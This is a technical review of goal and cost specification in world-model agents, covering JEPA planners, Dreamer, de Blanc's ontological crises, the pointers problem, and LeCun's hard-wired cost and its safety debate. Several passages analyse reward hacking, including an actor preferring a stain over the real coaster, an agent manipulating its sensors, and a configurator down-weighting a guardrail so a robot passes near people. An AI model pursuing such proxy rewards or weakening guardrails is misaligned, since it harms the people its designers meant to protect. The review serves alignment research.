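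The learned cost was not always the better one. With the weights that Maes and colleagues released, it raised success only from 14% to 34%, while recovered positions achieved 70%. Singh fitted the learned cost to embeddings of real pictures, but a planner scores predicted embeddings, and this model's predictions were less accurate. Retraining the cost on predicted embeddings as well did not close the gap. Separately, a planner's search may favor plans whose cost is wrongly low. Singh's study covers one environment with one training run per model, so it shows that the distance can be at fault but not how often.

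Training on the robot's own recordings also affects how strongly each feature influences the embedding. Maes and colleagues showed their model videos in which an object suddenly jumped to another place or changed colour. The jumps caused a large prediction error and the colour changes a much smaller one, which suggests that colour has little effect on the embedding. If so, the system would measure little difference between a goal picture with a red block and a table with a blue block in the same place. That is harmless if the designer doesn't care about colour, but the designer never specified that colour should be ignored.

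### Pictures, sentences and regions

A designer can also state the goal in words, or as a region that the robot should enter or avoid. The *Grounded World Model* of Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) takes an instruction in ordinary language. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) proposes Bayesian JEPA, a probabilistic version of the JEPA in which goals and constraints are probability distributions over future embeddings. In both cases, the cost combines a part written by the designer with a part learned in training.

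| System | The designer writes | Training determines |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | a picture and a distance formula | which scenes count as similar, from general images |
| LeWorldModel | a picture and a distance formula | which scenes count as similar, from the environment's recordings |
| Grounded World Model | an instruction | how well an imagined video matches the words |
| Bayesian JEPA | a goal picture, or a formula for a region | what the numbers in an embedding stand for |

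Li and colleagues froze a model that others had trained to find videos matching a text, and trained only a predictor, using robot videos without text. For each candidate movement, the predictor estimates the embedding of the resulting video. The frozen model converts this estimate and the instruction into unit vectors, and the cost is the negative cosine of the angle between them. The cost is −1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

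The test covered 288 simulated tasks with instructions and images that were new to the system, such as putting a certain cube on the picture of a certain animal. The planner completed 87%. Ten vision-language-action models, which are policies built on networks pretrained with images and text, completed 22% on average and 47% at best after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The test somewhat favoured the planner, which picked from 12 demonstrated motions while the policies had to generate theirs. Still, the policies generally moved well and failed by choosing the wrong cube or destination, so the difference was mostly in understanding the instruction. On a real Franka arm, the planner completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place tasks.

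To test the learned comparison on its own, Li and colleagues gave the planner the true future videos instead of predictions. The planner completed 93% of the test tasks with their main text-and-video model and 88% with another large one. It completed 33% with a smaller version of the main model and none with a CLIP-style video encoder, an older kind of model that matches images to captions. The instructions were identical and there were no prediction errors, so whether a sentence worked as a goal depended on the embedding space.

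Bayesian JEPA makes the separation explicit in its mathematics. It multiplies two probability distributions over the future embedding $Z$, one for what the world model expects and one, the prior, for what the designer wants:

$$p(Z\mid \text{past},\eta)\;\propto\;p_{\text{like}}(Z\mid \text{past})\times p_{\text{prior}}(Z\mid\eta)$$

where $\eta$ is the goal or constraint. For a goal picture, Huang suggests a bell curve centred on the picture's embedding. The negative logarithm of that curve is $\|Z-z_g\|^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, where $\sigma$ is the width of the curve. This is DINO-WM's cost with a different scale, and it has the same weakness at walls.

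A designer can instead write the prior by hand as $e^{-E(Z;\eta)}$, where the energy $E$ is high in regions the robot should avoid. This goal still depends on the learned representation, because the regions consist of embeddings and someone has to find out which embeddings are unsafe. Huang's experiment measures how well the models recover a signal from noisy data. It involves no robot pursuing a goal and doesn't test this step.

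Huang also allows a prior to act during training by penalising a world model whose predictions depart from it. This helps filter out noise, but a prior that expressed a task would break the separation between world model and cost. Huang warns that joint training could fit the model to particular tasks, and recommends adding task priors only after training.

A handwritten unsafe region may also become wrong when an engineer retrains the encoder. Rotating all the embeddings together doesn't change the distances between them or LeWorldModel's Gaussian regularization term, and the predictor can be adjusted to match. Two training runs can therefore, in principle, produce equally good world models that place unsafe states in different parts of the embedding space. A goal image moves with the other embeddings because the new encoder processes it too, but the handwritten region stays where it was.

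### When the goal loses its meaning

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a more general form of the same difficulty. An ontology here is the model an agent uses to describe its environment. If the agent's goal refers to things in that model, the goal may no longer be well defined when the agent adopts a better model. De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it needs a new way to tell which states are good.

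De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one. If $U$ is the utility (a reward, so higher is better) of each state in the old model, and $\phi$ maps each new state to old ones, the agent can use $U(\phi(s))$ for a new state $s$. To find $\phi$, a program searches for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model is a corridor with four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right end. When the corridor turns out to have five cells, the program maps the new right end to the old one, so the agent's goal is still to stand at the right end.

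That goal is easy to carry over because the agent can detect when it is at an end. If the goal had been the third cell of four, De Blanc's mapping would give the third of the five cells a utility of about 0.5 and the fourth a utility of 1, so the agent would go to the fourth. The designer may have meant "third from the left" or "next to last", which were the same cell in the old model. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It is too slow for large models and assumes that the agent's sensors and movements stay the same.

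A designer can also define the goal in terms of what the sensors record, which does not change when the model does. A goal image partly meets this description because any new encoder can process it, although the ranking of outcomes that nearly match the image may change with the encoder. De Blanc finds purely sensory goals unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world, and an agent could manipulate the sensor signal instead of changing that world.

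John Wentworth raised a related objection in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), whose title refers to the task of making a machine's goal point at what people actually care about. People value things they believe in but don't directly observe, and these things exist in their own models of the world. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of two possible worlds, one with a genocide in a remote country, and asks for a ranking. Unless the pictures show the genocide, the person ranks the worlds about equally, despite strongly preferring the one without it. *the pointers problem distilled* concludes that an AI trained on such rankings would satisfy people's estimates of their values instead of the values themselves. A goal picture of an intact cup has the same defect, because the cup could be cracked at the back.

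*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* replies that people had conflated several related problems under this name, and that the framing assumes someone wants to load human values into a machine, which not every approach to safety tries to do. This objection is strong for a robot that only moves cups, because its designer needs a good enough description of a cup in its place, not a theory of human values. It is weaker when the designer wants the robot to avoid harm in general.

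Even if a good enough world model contains the things people care about, finding them may require knowing what to look for and having reliable labels. Singh's result partly supports the idea that a model will contain them, since the model had learned the agent's position even though the planner's distance made poor use of it. But Singh already knew that position mattered and had 350 examples with the correct answer. People could also label examples for "the cup is undamaged", but their labels for "nobody in the room is worse off" would be estimates, so Wentworth's problem would return.

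## Learned rewards, critics and policies in Dreamer-style agents

A designer can't specify a goal such as "walk forwards quickly" or "lose as little health as possible" with a photograph. Engineers usually handle such goals with reinforcement learning, in which the designer writes a reward function and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and others have developed since 2019, do most of this learning inside a world model. They use the designer's reward to train a reward predictor, a critic and an actor. Once trained, a DreamerV3 agent chooses its actions with the actor alone and no longer needs the reward function.

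The Dreamer line began with PlaNet (2018), which learned a world model and a reward predictor. It chose actions with the cross-entropy method, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. Mylonas and Spyropoulos recount that Dreamer replaced this search with an actor and a critic trained on trajectories that the world model generates. DreamerV2 (2020) reached human level on a benchmark of 55 Atari games. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) report in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* that DreamerV3 handles more than 150 tasks, from games to simulated robots, with the same settings.

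### One training cycle of DreamerV3

The cycle starts when the agent acts and stores what its sensors record ($x_t$), its actions ($a_t$), the rewards ($r_t$) and a flag $c_t$, which is 0 when the episode ends and 1 otherwise. In the video game *Minecraft*, the reward function gives +1 the first time in an episode that the agent obtains each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond. It also adds 0.01 for each heart of health restored and subtracts 0.01 for each heart lost. Hafner and colleagues took the item milestones from an existing competition and did not investigate whether the health terms help.

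Next, the recordings train the world model. An encoder turns $x_t$ into a representation $z_t$, and a recurrent network carries a memory $h_t$ from step to step. The model first guesses $z_t$ from the memory alone. From $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, it then reconstructs the image, predicts the reward and predicts whether the episode continues. Training minimises three losses, summed over the time steps:

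$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}+\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{pred}}=-\ln p(x_t\mid z_t,h_t)-\ln p(r_t\mid z_t,h_t)-\ln p(c_t\mid z_t,h_t)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dyn}}=\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{sg}(q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t))\,\|\,p(z_t\mid h_t)]\big)$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rep}}=\max\big(1,\mathrm{KL}[q(z_t\mid h_t,x_t)\,\|\,\mathrm{sg}(p(z_t\mid h_t))]\big)$$

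The prediction loss is small when the model gives a high probability to what the agent recorded. The reward enters the world model's training through the middle term of this loss. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\mathrm{sg}$ is the stop-gradient from V-JEPA 2. The dynamics loss pulls the guess $p$ towards the encoder's output $q$, and the representation loss pulls $q$ towards $p$, which makes the encoder's output easier to predict. Neither loss has any effect once the divergence falls below 1, so they don't push the encoder to discard still more detail.

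In the third step, the agent learns without acting in the environment. Starting from recorded states, the actor picks actions and the world model predicts what follows for 16 steps. The reward predictor scores every imagined state because the designer's reward function cannot be applied to a list of numbers that does not represent a recorded event.

Finally, the imagined trajectories train the critic and the actor. The critic's estimate of the future reward from state $t$ is $v_t$, and its training target is the λ-return:

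$$R^\lambda_t=r_t+\gamma c_t\big((1-\lambda)\,v_{t+1}+\lambda R^\lambda_{t+1}\big),\qquad R^\lambda_T=v_T$$

The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count less. The return relies more on imagined rewards further along the trajectory when $\lambda$ is near 1, and more on the critic's estimate for the next state when $\lambda$ is near 0. DreamerV3 uses a discount of 0.997, and its preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), gives $\lambda$ as 0.95. Both versions of the DreamerV3 paper print $v_t$ inside the bracket, but the formula above uses $v_{t+1}$, the standard form and the one in the DreamerV2 paper.

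With a discount of 0.997, the critic matters a great deal. If the reward were the same at every step forever, the first 16 steps would contribute less than 5% of the discounted total, and the critic would have to estimate the rest.

The actor learns from the difference between the imagined return and what the critic expected:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{actor}}=-\sum_t\Big[\mathrm{sg}\Big(\frac{R^\lambda_t-v_t}{\max(1,S)}\Big)\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+\eta\,\mathrm H[\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)]\Big]$$

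An action $a_t$ becomes more likely in state $s_t$ if its return exceeds the critic's estimate, and less likely if it falls short. $S$ measures the spread of recent returns and keeps large rewards from dominating. The last term, weighted by $\eta = 0.0003$, is a small bonus for randomness that keeps the actor exploring. The agent then acts again, and the cycle repeats.

| Part | Where its content comes from | Role when the trained agent acts |
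|---|---|---|
| Reward function | the designer | none |
| Reward predictor | recorded rewards | none |
| Critic | predicted rewards on imagined trajectories, and some recorded ones | none |
| Actor | imagined returns, compared with the critic's estimates | chooses every action |

DreamerV3 samples its actions from the actor, without looking ahead. An engineer can read the reward function in a few lines of code, but those lines only describe what the actor was trained for, and its behavior can differ. In the *Minecraft* diamond challenge, all ten training runs found a diamond, but according to the preprint, agents obtained one in only 0.4% of episodes at the end of the training budget. Their average return was 9.1, so they had mostly learned to collect the items that come before the diamond.

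### A lookalike that scores higher

Suppose a robot's task is to put a cup on a coaster. The designer's reward is 1 when the cup stands on the coaster, and the trial ends then or after three steps. The table also has a dark round stain. The reward predictor was trained on few examples of stains, and it predicts a reward of 0.5 for any state in which the cup stands on one. The discount factor is 0.9.

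On one imagined path, the robot reaches the coaster at the third step. The predicted rewards are 0, 0 and 1, so the path's discounted value is 0.9² = 0.81. On the other path, the robot puts the cup on the stain at once and leaves it there. The predicted rewards are 0.5 at each step, for a discounted value of 0.5 + 0.45 + 0.405 = 1.355. The designer's function would give the second path 0, but the actor trains on the predicted rewards, so it learns to prefer putting the cup on the stain.

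The λ-return leads to the same choice. With $\lambda$ at 0.95 and an untrained critic that outputs 0 everywhere, the coaster path scores 0.731 and the stain path scores 1.293. As the critic learns the values of the later states, these scores approach 0.81 and 1.355. The predictor doesn't need to be very wrong for this to happen, because the stain path scores higher whenever the predictor gives the stain more than 0.30 per step.

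A score of 0.5 may be a fair estimate for a single image, if half of all such images had shown a real coaster. The error comes from counting that score three times, because a real success would have ended the trial. DreamerV3's prediction of whether the episode continues can limit this error. If the model also predicted a 50% chance that each stain state ends the trial, the second path would be worth only 0.826, nearly the same as the real success.

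While the agent is learning from its own experience, the mistake tends to correct itself. The actor steers the real robot to the stain, the designer's function returns 0, and the next round of training lowers the predictor's score. This correction doesn't happen if the agent learns only from old recordings or if its actor no longer changes.

Hafner and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem. At the start of training, randomly initialised reward predictors and critics could predict large rewards that had no basis in experience, which delayed learning. They now initialise the output weights of both networks to zero, so the agent starts without unfounded preferences. After that, the predictor's training targets come only from the designer's reward, but the recordings and the representation determine which new states resemble a success.

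### How much the reward shapes the model

Because the reward predictor is part of the world model, its errors also change the encoder and the recurrent network. DreamerV3 therefore fails the test of separate training, though how badly depends on how much those changes matter. In a relevant experiment on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value prediction signals or the input reconstruction signal from reaching the representation. Performance depended predominantly on reconstruction, which is not specific to the task.

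In an earlier version of the experiment, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) trained DreamerV2 on 55 Atari games in three ways, reported in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*. The first two columns compare its scores with a professional gamer's, where 1 means equally good. The third compares them with the human world record and caps each game's result at 1.

| DreamerV2 | Median, against gamer | Mean, against gamer | Mean, against record |
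|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.64 | 11.33 | 0.25 |
| Reward signal blocked | 1.68 | 6.18 | 0.24 |
| Image signal blocked | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

Without the reward signal, DreamerV2 did better on 15 games, worse on 22 and about the same on 18. Without the image signal, it did worse on 51 of 55. A few games on which the gamer scored poorly dominate the average in the middle column, which fell from 11.33 to 6.18 without the reward signal. So the reward signal mattered considerably in a few games and little in most. Hafner and colleagues suggest that blocking it helped in some games because a representation not trained on past rewards may generalise better to new situations.

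This helps a designer who wants separation, who could block the reward signal and lose little. Even with the signal blocked, however, the world model would still depend on the reward. In all three versions the actor pursued the reward while it collected the recordings, so the model learned most about the parts of each game where points were available. The experiments also trained a new agent for every game and never gave an existing world model a new reward, so they address only the first test of separation, not the second.

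### From the most separate design to the least

Other agents of this general kind let the reward in earlier, later or more forcefully.

| Design | What trains the world model | When the task reward enters |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | the agent's own recordings, collected out of curiosity | after exploration |
| Dreamer 4 | recorded video, then also rewards and human actions | in a second training phase |
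| DreamerV3 | images, rewards and episode ends | from the start |
| TD-MPC2 | the next embedding, rewards and values | from the start, without image reconstruction |
| MuZero | rewards, values and policies | from the start, as part of the only training signal |

In Plan2Explore (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020), the agent explores before it receives a task. Several small networks learn to predict the next embedding, and the agent is rewarded for reaching states on which they disagree. If five networks predict 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2, the variance is 0 and the agent earns no reward for reaching the state. If they predict 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the variance is 2.5 and the agent is rewarded for going there. Once exploration ends, the designer supplies a reward function, the program applies it to the stored recordings, and a new actor and critic learn inside the finished world model. No task reward has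 shaped that model, but the curiosity reward, which the designer also wrote, determined which states the recordings cover.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) set Dreamer 4 the task of obtaining diamonds in *Minecraft* without playing the game during training. Obtaining diamonds takes more than 20,000 consecutive mouse and keyboard actions. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Dreamer 4's world model was trained on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, which included the players' actions but no rewards.

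In a second phase, the same network learns to predict the rewards and the human players' actions for a given task, while it continues to train on video prediction. Hafner and colleagues designed the network so that its predictions of the future depend directly on actions, while the task can affect them only through the shared weights. In the third phase, the network is frozen, and only the actor and critic continue to learn, from imagined trajectories.

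Dreamer 4's world model is therefore more separate than DreamerV3's, but its actor has an additional source of direction. The actor begins as an imitation of the human players, and its training loss includes a penalty for departing from that imitation:

$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{prior}}(\cdot\mid s_i)\big],\qquad\beta=0.3$$

Here $\pi_{\text{prior}}$ is the frozen imitation policy and $N$ is the number of imagined states. When two ways of reaching an item have the same predicted reward, this term favours the way people usually took. That is probably desirable in *Minecraft*, but someone who reads only the reward function will miss part of what the agent was trained to do. The same is true of the crowd simulator whose critic learned from recorded pedestrians.

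TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) trains its encoder on errors in predicting the next embedding, the reward and the value, without reconstructing images. Two of these three signals come from the task. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (Pham and Bera, 2026) describes the model in TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, as task-oriented. To choose actions, TD-MPC2 searches a few steps ahead and adds a critic's estimate of the reward after that.

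MuZero, from Google DeepMind, plays Go, chess and Atari games by searching through a learned model. That model is trained only on rewards, values, and the moves its search recommends, so nothing requires its internal state to resemble the board or the screen. Blocking the image signal in DreamerV2 produced a roughly similar training scheme, and it scored very poorly. MuZero shows that a model trained on the task alone can work very well, though it used a large search and far more computing. According to Hafner and colleagues, the standard Atari version used 20 billion frames, compared with 200 million for DreamerV2.

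### The case for letting the task in

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) gave MuZero's approach a theory in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A critic's estimates have to satisfy a consistency rule: the value of a state is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. For a policy $\pi$ and a value function $v$, the right-hand side of that rule is

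$$(\mathcal T_\pi v)(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\big[r(s,a)+\gamma v(s')\big]$$

A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both give the same Bellman update in every state for every pair of a policy and a value function from the set. Such a model can still make wrong predictions about anything that doesn't affect these updates.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for putting any cup on a shelf, and the cups are red or blue. A value-equivalent model can treat "red cup on shelf" and "blue cup on shelf" as a single state and still compute every value correctly, so it can be smaller than a full model. If the designer later wants only red cups on the shelf, the model cannot represent the difference, and a new reward function will not help until someone retrains the model. Grimm and colleagues also found that fewer models qualify as value-equivalent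 as the set of policies and value functions they must get right grows, until only a perfect model of the environment is left. A designer could therefore make the reward function somewhat easier to replace by training the model on many different tasks at once.

The practical argument for task-trained models is called objective mismatch. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) pointed out that engineers train a world model to predict well and then use it to choose actions, although good prediction does not guarantee good action. They found that a model's one-step prediction accuracy did not always correlate with how well the robot or simulated body performed. A model can achieve a low loss by predicting the wallpaper and still be wrong about the moment when the fingers touch the cup. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) similarly argues that a robot's representation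 has to capture which actions change the scene, as well as what the scene looks like.

DreamerV2 did comparatively badly at the Atari game *Video Pinball*, and Hafner and colleagues suspected that this was because the ball occupies a single pixel. The model sees 64 by 64 pixels, so leaving out the ball gets only one pixel in 4,096 wrong. This example became a weaker argument for MuZero's approach when DreamerV3, which still learns mainly from reconstruction, scored about 941,000 in the game, against 775,000 for MuZero, according to Hafner and colleagues. Several things changed between DreamerV2 and DreamerV3, so it isn't clear which of them improved the score.

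Separating the world model from the reward can hurt performance through objective mismatch, but the Dreamer results suggest that the effect is often small, at least when the task-relevant features are visible and the agent collects its own data. The effect may be larger for a robot that has to feel for contact. Letting the reward shape the model makes sense for a system that will only ever do one task, but it becomes a greater disadvantage the more often the task changes.

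### Dreamer on physical robots

*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) first showed that a Dreamer agent could learn on real robots without a simulator. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) notes that the world model kept the structure it had in simulation and that the main change was the source of the data. In about an hour, a four-legged robot that started on its back learned to roll over, stand up and walk. When the researchers pushed it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again. The robot's reward combined terms for an upright body, the joint angles of a standing pose and forward speed.

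Two robot arms learned to move objects between bins from camera images, which took many hours. The reward was +1 for a grasp, −1 for dropping the object back into the same bin and +10 for releasing it in the other one. The program counted a grasp when the gripper closed only partway, so anything that kept the fingers apart could have earned the point. Rewarding such a false grasp would have been an error in the designer's own reward function, present before any network had learned to imitate it.

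Work in 2025 moved towards training in simulation first. In *Dream to Fly*, Romero, Shenai and colleagues used DreamerV3 to train drones to fly through a course of gates directly from camera pixels, and tested the result in real flight. Unlike earlier methods, theirs did not need an extra reward for keeping the camera pointed at the gates. Seeing the next gate helps the drone to pass it, so the racing reward alone can teach the drone to point its camera at the gates. This behaviour serves the supplied goal, although an observer might take it for a separate one. *DreamerNav* extended DreamerV3 to indoor navigation among moving obstacles, with training in simulation and small trials on two four-legged robots.

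There is less to report from 2026. The two surveys from May and June still use DayDreamer as their main example of a Dreamer-type agent on physical hardware, and much of the newest robot-arm work, including RoboJEPA, uses goal images and no reward. One reason is probably that letting a half-trained robot learn by trial and error is slow and often unsafe, as Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap point out in their case for Dreamer 4. Dreamer 4 instead learns entirely from recordings, but this was demonstrated in *Minecraft*, not in controlling a robot.

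### What happens when the designer changes the reward

Mylonas and Spyropoulos noted that a new goal can leave the world model intact while the parts tied to the task need adapting. For example, suppose the gripper on the rail earned a reward of 1 for arriving at +2, where the trial ended, and the discount is 0.9. A fully trained critic gives the positions −1, 0 and +1 the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1, because each position is one step closer to the reward than the last. The designer now moves the reward to −2, replaces the reward predictor with a correct new one, and changes nothing else.

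An agent like PlaNet, which has no critic or actor, adapts at once because its planner runs a new search at every step. If the planning horizon is long enough to reach −2, the agent goes there.

An agent that plans one step ahead and keeps the old critic can pursue either the new target or the old one, depending on where it starts. From −1, moving left earns the new reward of 1, while moving right is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it goes left to the new target. From 0, neither move earns an immediate reward. Moving left is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729 and moving right is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it goes right to the old target. TD-MPC2 plans several steps ahead, so it pursues the new target from farther away, but it still heads for the old target when the new one is beyond its planning horizon.

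DreamerV3 with a frozen actor goes right from both positions. The actor has no input describing the reward, so replacing the reward does not change its actions. The trainable critic in LeCun's proposal could also continue to reflect an old goal, even though the cost next to it is hard-wired.

Retraining removes the old goal gradually. The reward predictor needs examples of the new reward. If the stored recordings contain whatever the new reward depends on, a program can calculate new rewards for them, and the critic and actor can then relearn in imagination without any robot time. But the actor also generates the imagined trajectories, and it has learned to go right. DreamerV3 mixes 1% uniform randomness into the choice among a fixed set of actions, so with three possible moves, each has a probability of at least 1 in 300. Starting from 0, an actor that is otherwise certain would try left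 twice in a row about once in 90,000 attempts. The randomness bonus speeds up relearning once the critic has learned that going right no longer brings reward.

Gaps in the recordings can delay retraining further. An agent that stayed near +2 during training may have few recordings from the left end of the rail, so its world model may be poor there. Plan2Explore avoids much of this problem by visiting unfamiliar states before it has a task. Dreamer 4 can avoid some retraining because its actor takes a task description as input and can switch between the tasks it has trained on. A task outside that set still needs new reward data and more training, and the actor stays biased towards the human behaviour it learned to imitate unless the imitation training is replaced too.

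## LeCun's proposal for a hard-wired cost, and the dispute over its safety

Once trained, a Dreamer agent acts without using the reward function its designer wrote. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed a robot that would keep its cost function and use it to score its plans. Part of that function would be hard-wired so that learning could never alter it. LeCun has since presented designs of this kind as safe by construction. Steven Byrnes, who researches how to give brain-like AI good motives, replied in 2023 that nobody knows what to write in the hard-wired part.

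### Six modules, some of them built

LeCun calls his proposal a position paper and credits almost all of its ideas to earlier work. The proposed robot has six modules, some of which have counterparts in V-JEPA 2-AC.

| Module | Job in LeCun's proposal | Counterpart in V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | estimates the state of the world from the sensors | the frozen video encoder |
| World model | predicts the states that would follow from actions | the predictor trained on robot recordings |
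| Cost | scores states, using fixed drives and a trained critic | the distance to a goal picture |
| Actor | searches for low-cost actions, or applies a learned policy | search only |
| Short-term memory | stores states and their costs | no store of costs |
| Configurator | sets subgoals and adjusts the other modules | people, who chose the pictures and the timetable |

The actor works in two modes. In Mode-2, it is a planner that runs model-predictive control. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, which means a program can calculate how a small change in an action would change the cost. The planner can then improve one plan step by step instead of sampling hundreds. In Mode-1, the actor is a policy that learns by copying actions the planner has found, so a practised skill no longer needs planning.

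Dreamer agents already have critics, and in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* a real robot arm planned its own intermediate steps. But the full set of drives is still only a proposal, as is the configurator, which would decide what the robot works on next. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part and leaves open how it could learn to divide a task into subgoals.

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta to build world models at a startup, AMI Labs. The company describes systems that predict in an abstract representation space and plan actions "subject to safety guardrails", for uses such as industrial control, robotics and healthcare. Its statement doesn't mention an intrinsic cost, critic or configurator, so it is unclear whether AMI Labs is building the cost module LeCun proposed in 2022. In an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun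 and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs. The dispute over safety is therefore about a plan, and nobody can yet settle it by testing a finished robot.

### Inside the cost module

The cost of a state $s$ is the sum of the intrinsic cost $IC$ and the critic $TC$ (for "trainable cost"). Each of these is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

$$C(s)=IC(s)+TC(s),\qquad IC(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i\,IC_i(s),\qquad TC(s)=\sum_{j=1}^{l}v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

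The intrinsic terms are the robot's drives. LeCun suggests terms that work like pain and hunger and would rise with overloads, dangerous heat or a low battery. A legged robot might have a low cost when it stands up. Other drives would reward new situations and actions with a visible effect, to give the world model varied training data. Social drives could lower the cost when the robot is with people, receives praise or perceives joy in someone nearby, and raise it when someone is in pain.

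LeCun insists that neither learning nor anyone outside may modify the intrinsic cost, to prevent a collapse of behaviour or "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". If training could adjust the cost to make its own output small, the quickest solution would be to assign zero to every state, leaving the robot with nothing to minimize.

The critic, by contrast, has to learn to predict the intrinsic cost. Its training data come from the short-term memory, which stores the time $\tau$, the state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic cost $IC(s_\tau)$. In the simplest version, training retrieves a state together with the intrinsic cost recorded $\delta$ steps later, and minimises

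$$\|IC(s_{\tau+\delta})-TC(s_\tau)\|^2$$

Suppose a robot often enters a long corridor that leads away from its charger. Ten minutes later, the low-battery term is 8 on half of these trips and 0 on the others. The critic will learn to give the corridor entrance a cost of 4. The memory may also hold states that the world model only predicted during planning, so an error in the world model can carry over to the critic.

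The critic also scores progress towards subgoals. LeCun mentions that it could learn to do this by observing experts and inferring what they seem to be minimising. Like the critic in the crowd simulator, such a term adds a goal learned from recorded behaviour to the designer's cost.

Taken literally, the formulas also distort the intrinsic cost even when the critic is perfect, because the planner sums $C(s)$ over all predicted steps and can count the same cost twice. Suppose the planner looks three steps ahead and the critic predicts one step ahead. Plan A has an intrinsic cost of 10 at the third step, which the critic also adds at the second, so its total is 20. Plan B has an intrinsic cost of 15 at the first step. The critic has no earlier predicted state at which to add it again, so the total stays at 15. The planner picks B although A has the lower intrinsic cost. Applying the critic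 only to the last predicted state, as TD-MPC2 does, would fix this. The flaw is a small one in a sketch, but it shows that the planner does not minimise the intrinsic cost itself.

The configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ so that the robot can attend to different subgoals at different times. It can therefore change the robot's behavior even though the code for each cost term is fixed. Suppose a warehouse robot has one term for delay and one guardrail term for passing close to people. The direct route has a delay cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 5, and the detour has a delay cost of 5 and a guardrail cost of 0. With both weights at 1, the direct route totals 7 and the detour 5, so the robot takes the detour. If the configurator lowers the guardrail's weight to 0.5, the direct route totals 4.5, so the robot takes it and passes close to the people.

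LeCun saw part of this problem. He warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the drives, including guardrail terms, hard to control, and he would allow flexible adjustment only in the critic. But he does allow simple adjustments to the intrinsic cost, such as changing one weight. A designer could lock the guardrail's weight or set a minimum for it (the break-even point here is 0.6), but the formula for the intrinsic cost contains no such exception.

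### Why LeCun expects such a robot to be safe

LeCun (2024) called in lecture slides for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". *AMI not AGI?* transcribes part of a talk in Paris in which he used nearly the same words. Fine-tuning means further training a language model on examples of good answers. In the interview with LeCun and Manyika, LeCun argued that such examples cover common questions but leave out many rare ones, on which the system may fail badly.

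A guardrail in the cost function does not need an example of every situation. If a child runs into a workshop where no child has been before, the planner still scores each plan by how close the robot would come to a person. It will reject the dangerous plans as long as the world model predicts the child's position correctly and the cost function identifies the child as a person. LeCun thinks language models lack this check. At Brown University (2026) he called acting without being able to predict the consequences "a very bad way to produce an action".

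The design also supports his view that a drive to dominate does not come with intelligence. Improving the world model adds no term to the cost, so a robot that predicts people's behaviour perfectly still has only the drives its designers wrote. LeCun compares future machines to staff. In dig.watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he said "They'll do our bidding" even if they are smarter than us, and pointed out that professors and politicians already direct people smarter than themselves.

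LeCun does not claim that the guardrails will be easy to get right. In dig.watch's summary of a discussion, *Steering the future of AI*, he compares the risk to that of aeroplanes, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe. On this view, early robots will have faults in their cost functions, which engineers will find and repair while the robots are still weak.

If AMI Labs means "subject to" in the mathematical sense, its guardrails would be stricter than the weighted terms of 2022. The planner would then solve

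$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}}\sum_{t=1}^{T}c(s_t)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad g(s_t)\le 0\ \text{ for every } t$$

where $g$ is positive in any forbidden state. In the warehouse, the robot would take the detour however much delay it caused, because the planner could not trade closeness to people against speed. The company gives no formula, so this is only one reading. Even a strict limit would apply to predicted states, and a person whom the world model overlooks would not trigger it.

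The argument also covers only planned actions. In Mode-1 the policy chooses actions without evaluating their cost, so no guardrail checks them. A policy that copies safe plans will usually be safe in familiar situations, but in unfamiliar ones it can fail, which is the same long-tail problem that LeCun criticises in language models. Engineers could restore the check by first running the policy's proposed action through the world model and the cost, but this would give up some of the speed that is the reason for using the policy.

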